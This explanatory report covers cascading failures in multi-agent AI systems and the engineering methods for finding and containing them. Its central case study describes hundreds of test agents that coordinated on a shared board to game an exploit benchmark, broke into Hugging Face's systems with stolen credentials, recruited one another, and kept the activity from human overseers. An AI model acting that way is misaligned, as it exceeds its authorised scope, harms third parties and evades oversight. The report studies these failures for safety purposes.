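The same two agents also reinforced each other's weak reasoning. A researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents rightly rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking through the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Each then treated the other's agreement as support, although it was not independent confirmation because both had relied on the same account.

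### How participation spread in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces how this happened. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, took part in the investigation.

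OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the specified way, and agents given these impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. One of them found a place where other agents could read its messages and asked for help there.

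| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | An agent posts the first message on what becomes the main board |
| 3 hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | One agent finds a way into Hugging Face's systems. Another repeats it and posts the result |
| 11 July, 08:00 to 09:00 | More agents join the attack than in any other hour |
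| 11 July, about 16:00 | Most messages on the board concern the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board. Growth slowed after the first three hours, and many of the later arrivals came from batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so this was not a chain in which each agent brought in several more. The agents also shared one board rather than communicating through separate links. Any agent that found it could read what the others had posted, including posts by agents that had stopped running, so a single post could influence hundreds of agents.

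Participation in the attack spread faster than use of the board had. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed the way in, and the share then rose above 90%. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of those joined quickly, though some may have helped only briefly. About 700 agents took part in total, so at least 167 came from outside that group. Agents that found the board during the attack joined the attack very soon after arriving. Many of the other 500 or so of the 1,200 agents were not using the board at the time, so not all of them had declined to take part.

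### A false warning about the scorer

Within hours, agents on the board had found the correct answers by a method the test did not allow. They expected a scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness, so they did not simply submit the answers. OpenAI had not implemented this check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the answers.

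The belief was reasonable because the instructions stated that other methods would fail, and the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym. They passed the belief on as a warning. About ten hours after the board began, its founder told a newcomer with the same task that the scorer was strict about how an agent reached its answer. Agents called any member that had already seen its answer "poisoned", and some told new arrivals not to look.

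These well-meant warnings increased the harm. Without them, some agents might have submitted an answer and finished. Instead, they stayed on the board and looked for ways to deceive a check that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

The warnings also helped agents recruit each other. Some of the board's projects needed an agent to run an experiment that would probably ruin that agent's own task. One agent had promised to do this and then tried to delay. Another pressed it to go ahead, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent appears to have agreed, although it still had a score to lose because nobody was checking how agents got their answers.

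Agents on the board did correct other mistakes. One agent predicted, on very little evidence, when a wave of resets would hit the agents' computing environments, and others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. Another such prediction led some agents to hurry their plans for a reset that did not come. After an agent volunteered for a risky experiment and never reported back, others correctly warned everyone not to repeat it, and the agents became much more cautious.

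The belief about the scorer was harder to correct because an agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer. An agent that tried the forbidden answer and passed would usually have been gone before it could tell the others, so the agents still on the board were those that had not tried it.

### Why agents joined

METR used an AI model to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many agents gave several reasons.

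| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter cited an assignment, so most were not recruited through orders. For many agents, it was evidently enough to see that a way in existed, that it might reveal something about the scorer, and that others were already using it. The post that set off the rush was also true, since the method worked, so a system that screened the board's messages for false claims would have let it through.

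Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one concluded that the activity was malicious and refused. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for approval first. It dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

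These objections stayed among the agents. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human or anyone else outside the board, but none that did. Some agents instead sent their concerns to the board, where nearly every reader was taking part in the attack.

### Why activity fell

Most of the decline in the attack came when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, but thinks an outside process ended their runs. The agents had also found little that helped them deceive the scorer, and one leading coordinator seemed to lose interest for that reason. Hugging Face then cut off the rest. In the terms of the spread model, agents left the alerted state mainly because something removed them, not because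 other agents talked them out of the attack, so the decline is not evidence that such a group recovers by itself.

### How reliable the accounts are

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them very long. They relied on AI agents to read the records and found that these AI readers made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not closely check how the 100 agents' reasons were sorted, so the order of the reasons in the table is more reliable than the exact numbers. Missing data are a smaller problem because the records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

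OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates the investigation covered and removed some details before publication. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR's findings are consistent with this, but METR gives more weight to the conditions that people had created, such as impossible tasks and enough computing budget for some agents to run for days. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's requests. OpenAI's account covers a longer period and includes two claims that METR did not investigate: that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, and that they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

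### One fault or a shared disposition?

This was a cascade if the messages led agents to do things they would not otherwise have done. Most of them would probably not have attacked Hugging Face without the messages, because one agent found the way in and the others learned of it from the board. The attack was therefore a cascade, though it spread through agents recruiting one another as well as through errors. The false belief about the scorer spread partly through messages too, but agents could also get it directly from the ExploitGym paper and their instructions. Nobody has measured how many got it from each source.

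About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model, and many were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. The agents had the same training and faced the same kind of impossible task, so their tendencies to cheat and to help other agents had a common cause and could arise without messages between them.

The strongest evidence for a common cause is that agents began messaging one another again after OpenAI erased an earlier message board. On 6 July, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system the agents had been using to communicate, which wiped all their messages. Amazon's engineers had ended the S3 failure in much the same way, but here the remedy lasted only about two days. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon some of the new agents were leaving messages for one another. About five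 hours later, another agent set up the main board without knowing the first one existed.

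## How can engineers find these failures in advance?

OpenAI learned how its agents would behave together only after they had broken into another company's systems. Engineers have several methods for finding such failures earlier, most of them decades older than language models. The easiest way to see what each method finds and misses is to apply them all to one system, such as the fleet of fifty robots in which any stop alert stops every robot. Each robot raises a false alert on 1% of days, so the whole fleet stops on 39.5% of days.

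### Listing what can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for which the US military published a procedure in 1949, starts from the parts. Analysts list each component, the ways it can fail, and what each failure does locally and to the whole system. A few rows for the fleet might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Effect on the robot | Effect on the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Reports an obstacle where the floor is clear | Stops and sends an alert | All fifty robots stop |
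| Laser scanner | Misses a real obstacle | Keeps driving | No robot receives a warning |
| Radio | Sends nothing | Stops without warning the others | The others may drive into the hazard |
| Wheel motor | Seizes | Stands in the aisle | Robots behind it stop |

Many teams also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. The result depends on how far the analysts follow each effect. Suppose they give the false obstacle a 5 for frequency and a 4 for difficulty of detection. They might give it a 2 for severity if they think only of one robot, for a product of 40, but an 8 if they follow the alert to the other forty-nine, for a product of 160. FMEA can therefore reveal the fleet stop only if someone who knows the scanner also knows the alert rule.

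Analysts normally consider one failure at a time. If each robot can fail in 20 ways, the fleet has 1,000 single failures, which a team can sort into types and work through. But it also has nearly half a million pairs of failures, too many to work through the same way. The table also has no row for the jam in aisle 5, because nothing was broken when forty robots took a sensible detour around a real spill.

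### Working back from the group failure

A fault tree works backward from the group failure. Analysts ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those events, until they reach failures whose probabilities they can estimate. They join causes with an OR gate if any one is enough, and with an AND gate if all must happen together. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

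A single false alert can stop the fleet when no hazard is present, so the tree for this failure is an OR gate with fifty branches, which gives the same 39.5%. If a robot detects people with both a laser scanner and a camera, its failure to stop for a person needs an AND gate, because both must miss the person. Suppose each misses a person once in a thousand times. If they fail independently, both miss the same person 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or once in a million.

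But dust could cover both sensors, or one software update could disable both. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s, allows for this by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables the other channel too. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the spread model.) If each channel fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is:

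P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in ten thousand, which is about a hundred times the probability calculated from the tree with independent branches.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

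Adding a third channel makes the system a thousand times safer in the top row but hardly any safer in the bottom row. Halving the shared fraction from 10% to 5% would nearly halve the risk. The model somewhat understates the benefit of a third channel, because it assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. The shared fraction is also hard to know, and engineers usually estimate it from operating records or checklists of what the channels have in common.

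Ignoring a common cause can also make a system look worse than it is. This happens at an OR gate, where any one fault is enough to cause the failure. Suppose low sun dazzles each of fifty scanners on 1% of days, and one dazzled scanner is enough to stop the fleet. Engineers who treat the scanners as independent will predict a stop on about 39% of days. If the sun dazzles all fifty on the same days, the fleet stops on only 1% of days.

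Language models that check one another are also likely to share failures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, cites a comparison of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than a tree with independent branches would imply. The 60% is not a beta factor, though, because it doesn't measure how often one model fails when the other does.

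Analysts can draw a fault tree only for a group failure they have already thought of. An ordinary fault tree also can't contain a loop, so it can't represent two robots that each stand still because the other is in the way.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Neither method is good at finding failures that happen while every part of the system works. Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who disputed Perrow's view that such accidents are inevitable, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find these failures. She and John Thomas set out its four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018).

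Analysts begin by stating the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the fleet, the losses might be an injury and a day's missed deliveries. The corresponding hazards are a robot moving too close to a person and the fleet standing still when nothing is wrong.

Engineers then draw the control structure, which shows what each controller can command and what information it has. In each robot, a controller commands the motors based on scanner readings and incoming alerts. A human supervisor can restart the fleet. The drawing can already expose a gap, such as the fact that robots in this fleet have a message for reporting a hazard but none for reporting that it has gone.

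The third step is to go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which for the command "stop" could be:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example in the fleet |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A robot does not stop for a person in its path |
| The controller gives it | A robot stops on a relayed alert about a hazard that has gone |
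| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A robot stops only after it has entered the spill |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A robot drives on while the person is still in the aisle |

In the last step, analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, at 10:00, robot 7 detects a spill in aisle 4 and sends an alert. Robot 12 stores the alert but drives behind steel shelving and loses its radio link. Staff clean the floor at 10:05, and the supervisor restarts the fleet. At 10:20, robot 12 regains its link and relays the alert, marked with the time of the relay. Robot 31 therefore treats the spill as new and stops, and so does every other robot. The scanner had detected a real spill, the radio worked as designed, and robot 31 followed its rule.

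Analysts can derive a requirement from this scenario. Every alert must carry the time and source of the original observation, no relay may change them, and a robot must not stop for an observation older than a set limit unless its own scanner confirms the hazard. Analysts must then check this requirement against the other hazard. If the limit is ten minutes and staff take fifteen to reach a spill, robots will start driving towards it before staff arrive.

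STPA can also reveal the jam in aisle 5 if the analysts include "take a detour" among the commands, since that command is unsafe when the aisle is already full. It gives no probabilities, so the fleet's owner can't use it to estimate whether a stale alert will arrive once a week or once in ten years. Analysts will also miss the problem with robot 12 if they leave the relays out of their diagram.

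### Putting faults in on purpose

Engineers can also cause faults deliberately and measure what happens, a method called fault injection. Zhou and colleagues explain that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a working system. Engineers can inject the faults into real machines, or into a simulation if a mistake could hurt someone.

| Alert to inject | Example | What to look for |
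|---|---|---|
| False | Robot 7 reports a spill on a dry floor | How many robots stop, and whether any of them checks |
| Late | A true report arrives after staff have cleaned the floor | Robots that stop for a hazard that has gone |
| Repeated | Robot 7 sends the same report 100 times in a minute | Robots that count each copy as new evidence or have no time for other work |
| Contradictory | Robot 7 reports aisle 4 blocked and robot 8 reports it clear | Robots that keep changing direction |

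For each test, engineers should record the share of agents affected, how long the alert took to spread, and how long the group took to recover. They should count the group as recovered only when deliveries return to normal, because queues may last long after the alert clears. These measurements can point to different repairs. Suppose a false alert stops all fifty robots within two seconds, and deliveries take 25 minutes to return to normal. No supervisor could have stopped the spread, but a better restart procedure would save most of the lost time.

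Testing each robot alone would reveal almost none of these failures. A robot passes if it stops within a second of receiving an alert, so all fifty can pass even though one false alert will stop the whole fleet. A trial with ten robots would also be misleading, because a fleet that small stops on only 9.6% of days.

Test results also depend on how many faults occur at once. The ten units that shared a load of 850 would pass every test that removed one unit but would fail if two were removed together.

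Engineers need to repeat each test because chance affects whether a false alert spreads. With a branching ratio of 1.2, about two-thirds of false alerts die out, so an engineer who injects one alert and sees no cascade has learned little. Eight injections give at least a 95% chance of seeing a large cascade. If only one alert in a hundred spreads widely, the same chance requires about 300 injections.

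Simulation makes 300 runs practical, but it can only reproduce effects that its designers included. Engineers who model only the fleet's radio links will not see robots jamming an aisle. Even a good model can underestimate a problem. In tests by Gunter and colleagues, the simulated line of cars slowed far less than the real one.

### Fault injection in teams of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model rarely crashes when it receives a bad message. It usually uses the message to write a fluent answer, so testers have to check for wrong content as well as for errors and time-outs. They also need to know how the agent should have behaved. *FLARE* (2026), which applies automated testing to teams of these agents, points out that the definition of what an agent should do is often scattered among prompts, descriptions, code comments and configuration files.

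In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing teams, which ran first on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT's agents write software in a fixed sequence of roles. In Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables, a judge agent checks each answer and sends back those it finds wrong. In Camel, two agents work together on online shopping tasks.

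They inserted faults in three ways, none of which changes the team's own program. They altered instructions, for example by telling an agent to trust everything another agent sends. They intercepted an agent's output and rewrote it, so that an order for a silk scarf became one for wool socks. They also interfered with delivery by repeating messages, making them circulate or sending them to the wrong agents.

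Their main measure is a robustness score, which takes the tasks a team solved without a fault and gives the share it still solved with one. The ranges below cover both models.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that agents cannot carry out | 44% to 56% | Above 89% |
| Unclear or overlapping roles | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| An order to trust other agents, plus a planted error | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
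| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Repeated, circulating or misdirected messages | Above 93% | Not tested |

Table-Critic's loop of checking and correcting probably explains much of its advantage, though the two teams also did different work. In the blind trust test, Jia and colleagues told the judge agent not to check anything and then planted errors for it to find. GPT-5, the stronger model, did far worse than DeepSeek-V3 because it mostly obeyed, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway. But when Jia and colleagues planted a false statement in MetaGPT without such an order, GPT-5 preserved 45% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3 only 23%, so weaker models are not safer in general.

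The last row is the closest to a flood of alerts, but it covers only MetaGPT, because Jia and colleagues could not run these tests on the other two teams, which have no separate message system. Ordinary program code in MetaGPT removes duplicate messages and delivers each message only to the roles that need it, so the agents never had to cope with the faults. The result is good evidence for such filters, but engineers cannot use it to predict how a team without them would behave.

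Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. Language models vary from run to run, so a team might fail on a second attempt even without a fault, and that failure would be wrongly attributed to the fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 38% of its tasks with GPT-5 in normal conditions. Its scores therefore rest on about 95 tasks and are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. The low scores for contradictory instructions are also hard to interpret, since an agent that notices the contradiction but cannot ask about it may fail whatever it does.

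The study also measured how often agents noticed a fault, how often they repaired it, and how often the task then succeeded. With faulty tool commands, agents repaired every fault they noticed, but in the worst case only about 61% of those tasks succeeded. Jia and colleagues did not measure the share of agents affected or the time to spread, so their results are better evidence of whether a team survives a fault than of how the fault spreads.

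Tracing that path requires a record of every message. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults between agents, in calls to the model and in calls to other software. The tool saves matching records of a normal run and a faulty one, but engineers still have to compare them themselves.

### When nobody sees the whole system

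In their 2025 report, also from Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues advise organisations that control all their agents to test in stages, starting where failures do little harm. They recommend combining simulations, operating data, comparisons with existing systems and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. They argue that no single test reliably predicts how language-model agents will behave in use, so confidence should come from several kinds of evidence that agree.

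In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest more specific tests. One is to inject faults wherever agents hand over work or use memory, tools and outside services, and measure whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. Another is to test the human supervisors by slipping known errors into the actions they have to approve. In the warehouse, this would mean mixing a few false alerts into a normal shift and counting how many the supervisor clears correctly. Reid and colleagues present these tests as options to choose from according to the risk. They admit that testing a whole system is expensive and that simplified tests may not match real use.

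Much of the 2026 report is about agents that belong to different organisations. Suppose two companies share the warehouse, with 25 robots each. Each company first tests its fleet separately and finds that it stops on 22% of days. Once they connect the fleets, both stop on 39.5% of days. On about 44% of those days, none of a given company's robots raised an alert, so its records don't show the cause of the stop.

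Messages can also change meaning when they pass between two companies' agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents handle the format correctly, so each company's own tests would pass.

Reid and colleagues propose that the organisations agree to test their agents together in a shared environment, report incidents to one another, and keep signed records that investigators can combine afterwards. Someone also has to monitor the agents as a group, because a pattern spread over several companies may look normal to each of them. If joint tests are impossible, a company can test against imitations of the other companies' agents, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how the real ones work.

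On the open internet, a company may not know whose agents it is dealing with, and Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any of them could be hostile. Engineers also have few past failures to learn from, because public databases mostly record those that caused visible harm, and companies have reason not to disclose smaller ones.

### Can anyone foresee every accident?

Perrow would expect all these methods to miss something. He argued that in a complex, tightly coupled system, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. Lists and trees contain only what engineers thought of, and half a million pairs of failures are too many for them to consider.

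Researchers who study high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations run dangerous, complicated operations for years with very few serious accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes carrier crews that train constantly, check one another's work and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision. Even the most junior sailor on deck can and must halt flight operations if they see a danger. The robots' stop alert follows the same rule, but a carrier crew can look at what the sailor saw and decide whether to resume.

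Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba after a satellite came into view while a test tape was simulating an attack. Fault injection carries a similar risk, because a test alert in a live system can become a false alert.

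Neither side is easy to prove wrong. An organisation counts as highly reliable until it has a disaster, and a system that hasn't had one may have been lucky. The examples also support the high-reliability view less than they seem to. Dulac, Marais and Leveson cite air traffic control as a system that designers deliberately made loosely coupled, so its good record can't show that a well-run organisation alone can keep a tightly coupled system safe.

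The ARPANET failure suggests a position between the two. There are only 41,664 ways to choose three of its 64 sequence numbers, and a computer could have checked them all for loops. Engineers could have found the fault this way, but someone first had to suspect that three such numbers might circulate together. Methods such as STPA make engineers more likely to consider such possibilities, but don't guarantee that they will.

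The habits of high-reliability organisations are also of limited use once a failure has started, because agents can bring down a group before a person has read the first alert. They are more useful beforehand, especially the habit of studying small failures that came to nothing. In the fleet, engineers can count how many relays each false alert caused and estimate the branching ratio from the average. But if the true ratio is 1.2 and every alert so far has happened to die out, the records will show an average of about 0.82, which looks safe. Engineers can check for this by working out how likely it is that so many alerts would all die out. Ten harmless alerts in a row are good evidence against a ratio of 1.2, because they would occur only about 2% of the time, but almost no evidence against 1.05, where they would occur roughly 35% of the time.

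## What keeps an alert from spreading too far, and at what cost?

If agents shared no alerts, one agent's false alert could not affect the others, but each agent would have to detect every danger for itself. Fish in a school don't have to, because they react to each other's movements. Herbert-Read, Buhl and colleagues (2015), in *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups*, startled schools with a simulated attack and found that the few fish that detected the danger set off an escape wave by changing speed and direction. According to *Parasite infection disrupts escape behaviours in fish shoals*, such waves can protect fish that never detected the predator, but members that do not respond can interrupt them. Making agents slower to accept an alert or pass it on makes them more like those unresponsive fish, so each limit on spread also removes some protection against real danger.

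### Requiring more than one report

A quorum is the number of agents that must report the same thing before the group acts on it. In the fleet of fifty robots, where each raises a false alert on 1% of days, the probability that exactly k robots do so on the same day is:

P(k) = [50! / (k!(50 − k)!)] × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

This gives a 60.50% chance of no false alerts on a given day, 30.56% of one and 7.56% of two. If a single report can stop the fleet, the fleet stops needlessly on 39.5% of days, or 144 days a year. Requiring two reports cuts this to 8.9% (33 days a year), and requiring three cuts it to 1.4% (5 days).

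The table compares this gain with two costs, assuming that each scanner detects 90% of the hazards in its view. The third column covers the case where low sun also dazzles all fifty scanners on 1% of days.

| Reports needed | Needless stops, separate faults | Needless stops, with low sun as well | Fleet stops for a hazard in one robot's view | Fleet stops for a hazard in three robots' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
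| 1 | 39.5% | 40.1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 9.9% | 0% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of two, the whole fleet stops only when two robots report a hazard. A robot that sees a person step into an aisle still stops, but the other forty-nine keep driving if none of them has a clear view.

Raising the quorum also helps less when false alerts share a cause. Going from one to three reduces needless stops by a factor of about 29 if all the faults are separate, but only about 17 if low sun sometimes dazzles every scanner at once. Even a quorum of fifty would not prevent needless stops on the 1% of days when that happens.

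Requiring a quorum's alerts to agree on location can work better than requiring more alerts. The 8.9% figure includes any day with two false alerts, even if they come from opposite ends of the building. If both must concern the same one of ten aisles, and false alerts are equally likely in each, the fleet stops needlessly on about 1.2% of days. That is slightly less often than if it required three reports from anywhere, and confirming a real hazard takes one fewer robot.

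### Which failures the other measures block

A quorum doesn't prevent the failures that occur when a true alert makes every agent respond at once or when a message breaks the agent that receives it, but engineers have other measures for both.

| Measure | False alert that receivers believe | True alert that everyone acts on at once | Alert that breaks or overloads the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
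| Independent confirmation | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| Naming the original source | Prevents double counting | No effect | Lets receivers drop repeats |
| Integrity checks and expiry | Block damaged or old alerts | No effect | Block some damaged alerts |
| Graded responses | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm | Little effect |
| Separate thresholds for starting and ending a response | Little effect | Prevent rapid switching | Reduce the number of messages |
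| Randomly spaced retries | No effect | Spread out the load | Spread out the load |
| Rate limits | Slow the spread | Slow the responses | Block floods |
| Reserve capacity | No effect | Absorbs the extra load | Absorbs small floods |
| Groups that can be cut off | Contain it | Contain it | Contain it |
| A human able to stop all messages | Ends the spread, but late | Ends it if messages sustain it | Ends the flood, but late |

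### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

Some of the best evidence for independent confirmation comes from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes NORAD's two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars track the missile itself. Other heat sources can produce satellite readings that resemble a launch, but radar doesn't measure heat, so it provides an independent check.

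On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, says that someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning computers. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that ten interceptor aircraft took off and missile bases went on low-level alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers meanwhile checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites. Neither the satellites nor the radars showed an attack, and the alert ended after about six minutes.

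A faulty chip caused the false warnings of June 1980. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers, indicated that submarines had launched two missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre also received a warning of a submarine launch.

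Hart and Goldwater explain how one chip misled two command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, which was in the equipment that prepared the messages, randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The officers had three reasons to reject the result: the sensors showed nothing, the supposed attack followed no sensible pattern, and the posts were receiving different numbers. If the chip had sent every post the same plausible number, their agreement might have looked like confirmation, even though it would have had a single cause.

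The warning system passed the most important test, since nobody launched anything. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators also doubted whether the controllers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Confirming alerts has a serious drawback, because officers who are busy explaining a false alert may be slow to believe a true one.

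### Checking the message and its source

NORAD's engineers changed the line-test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings. This precaution is easy and useful, since a change in one digit should not turn a routine message into an alarm.

They also added a cyclic redundancy check, a strong form of checksum. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special kind of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainder differs. But as on the ARPANET, if the sender had calculated the code after the fault changed the message, the code would have matched the wrong numbers. No such code would have stopped the 1979 warning either, because it arrived exactly as the computer had produced it.

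Repairs to a warning system can also fail. According to the Department of Defense's memorandum to the president, *False Missile Alert* (1980), technicians changed a program after the error on 3 June so that it would recognise a repeat. When the error recurred on 6 June, the program did not immediately identify it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

If each alert is labelled with its original source, the receiver can recognise relayed copies. It can count three alerts labelled "robot 7, 10:00" as one observation and keep its belief at the correct 15% instead of raising it to 98%. The label also lets operators ignore one faulty sender, as the ARPANET's engineers did with IMP 50. But ignoring a sender blocks its true alerts too, and robots with different labels may still have the same defect.

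If alerts expire after a set time, a robot that sees a hazard has to keep renewing its alert while the hazard remains. Suppose it sends a renewal every minute, 10% of renewals get lost, and an alert expires after three minutes without one. The chance of losing a given three renewals in a row is 0.1%. But if the robot's radio fails completely, the others will start driving into the hazard three minutes later.

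Checking content is harder when the messages are ordinary text. Xie and colleagues built a screening layer for language-model agents that compares claims in messages with confirmed facts, but this takes considerable time and computing.

### Responding by degrees

NORAD's procedure also limited how far a false alert could go by dividing the response into three stages. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and allowed first steps to protect aircraft and command posts. Only a missile attack conference involved the president.

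| Stage | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display conferences, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 |

These figures come from Hart and Goldwater, but GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. With either count, the early stages let the sensors stay sensitive, because most detections required only a short discussion among duty officers.

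A fleet could use the same idea by having robots slow down after one report and stop only after two. If only one robot saw a hazard, its report would still give the others some protection, though a slow robot can also injure someone.

Alert stages work poorly if each one triggers actions that nobody can halt. On 3 June, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference normally included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no missiles were coming.

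### How reef fish adjust their sensitivity

Agents can also change how readily they respond to alerts. For *Wild animals suppress the spread of socially transmitted misinformation* (2023), Fahimipour, Gil and colleagues filmed groups of wild fish feeding on a coral reef. With no predator present, a fish suddenly fled once every 7.7 minutes on average, often because another fish had charged at it. This was a false alarm for the rest of the group, and usually no other fish fled.

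Crowding hardly changed this. The amount of movement that each fish could see varied more than tenfold as the group grew or shrank, but the number that fled did not rise with it. Fahimipour and colleagues reconstructed what each fish could see and compared several rules for when it would flee. Rules that added up or averaged the neighbours' movements predicted the behaviour poorly. A better rule divided the movement a fish saw at that moment by a constant plus the movement it had recently seen:

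signal strength = current movement / (constant + recent movement)

If the constant is 1, a movement of 2 produces a signal of 2 after a quiet period, but only 0.5 when the recent movement was 3. A fish among restless neighbours therefore needs a stronger sign before it flees. In simulations, the best-connected fish were relatively unlikely to respond to a false alarm, whereas under simple contagion they spread false alarms the most.

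The evidence for this rule comes from fitting models to video, not from changing what the fish saw. Fahimipour and colleagues filmed groups without predators, so their data cannot show how often the lower sensitivity would make a fish miss a real attack. Two other works suggest that fish still distinguish real threats. *The case against efficiency* notes that true alarms can spread through entire schools. In *Reef fish escape responses selectively match predator attack speeds*, Neven, Faber and Martin (2026) found that reef fish fled from simulated objects approaching at a predator's attack speed but never from those approaching at cruising speed.

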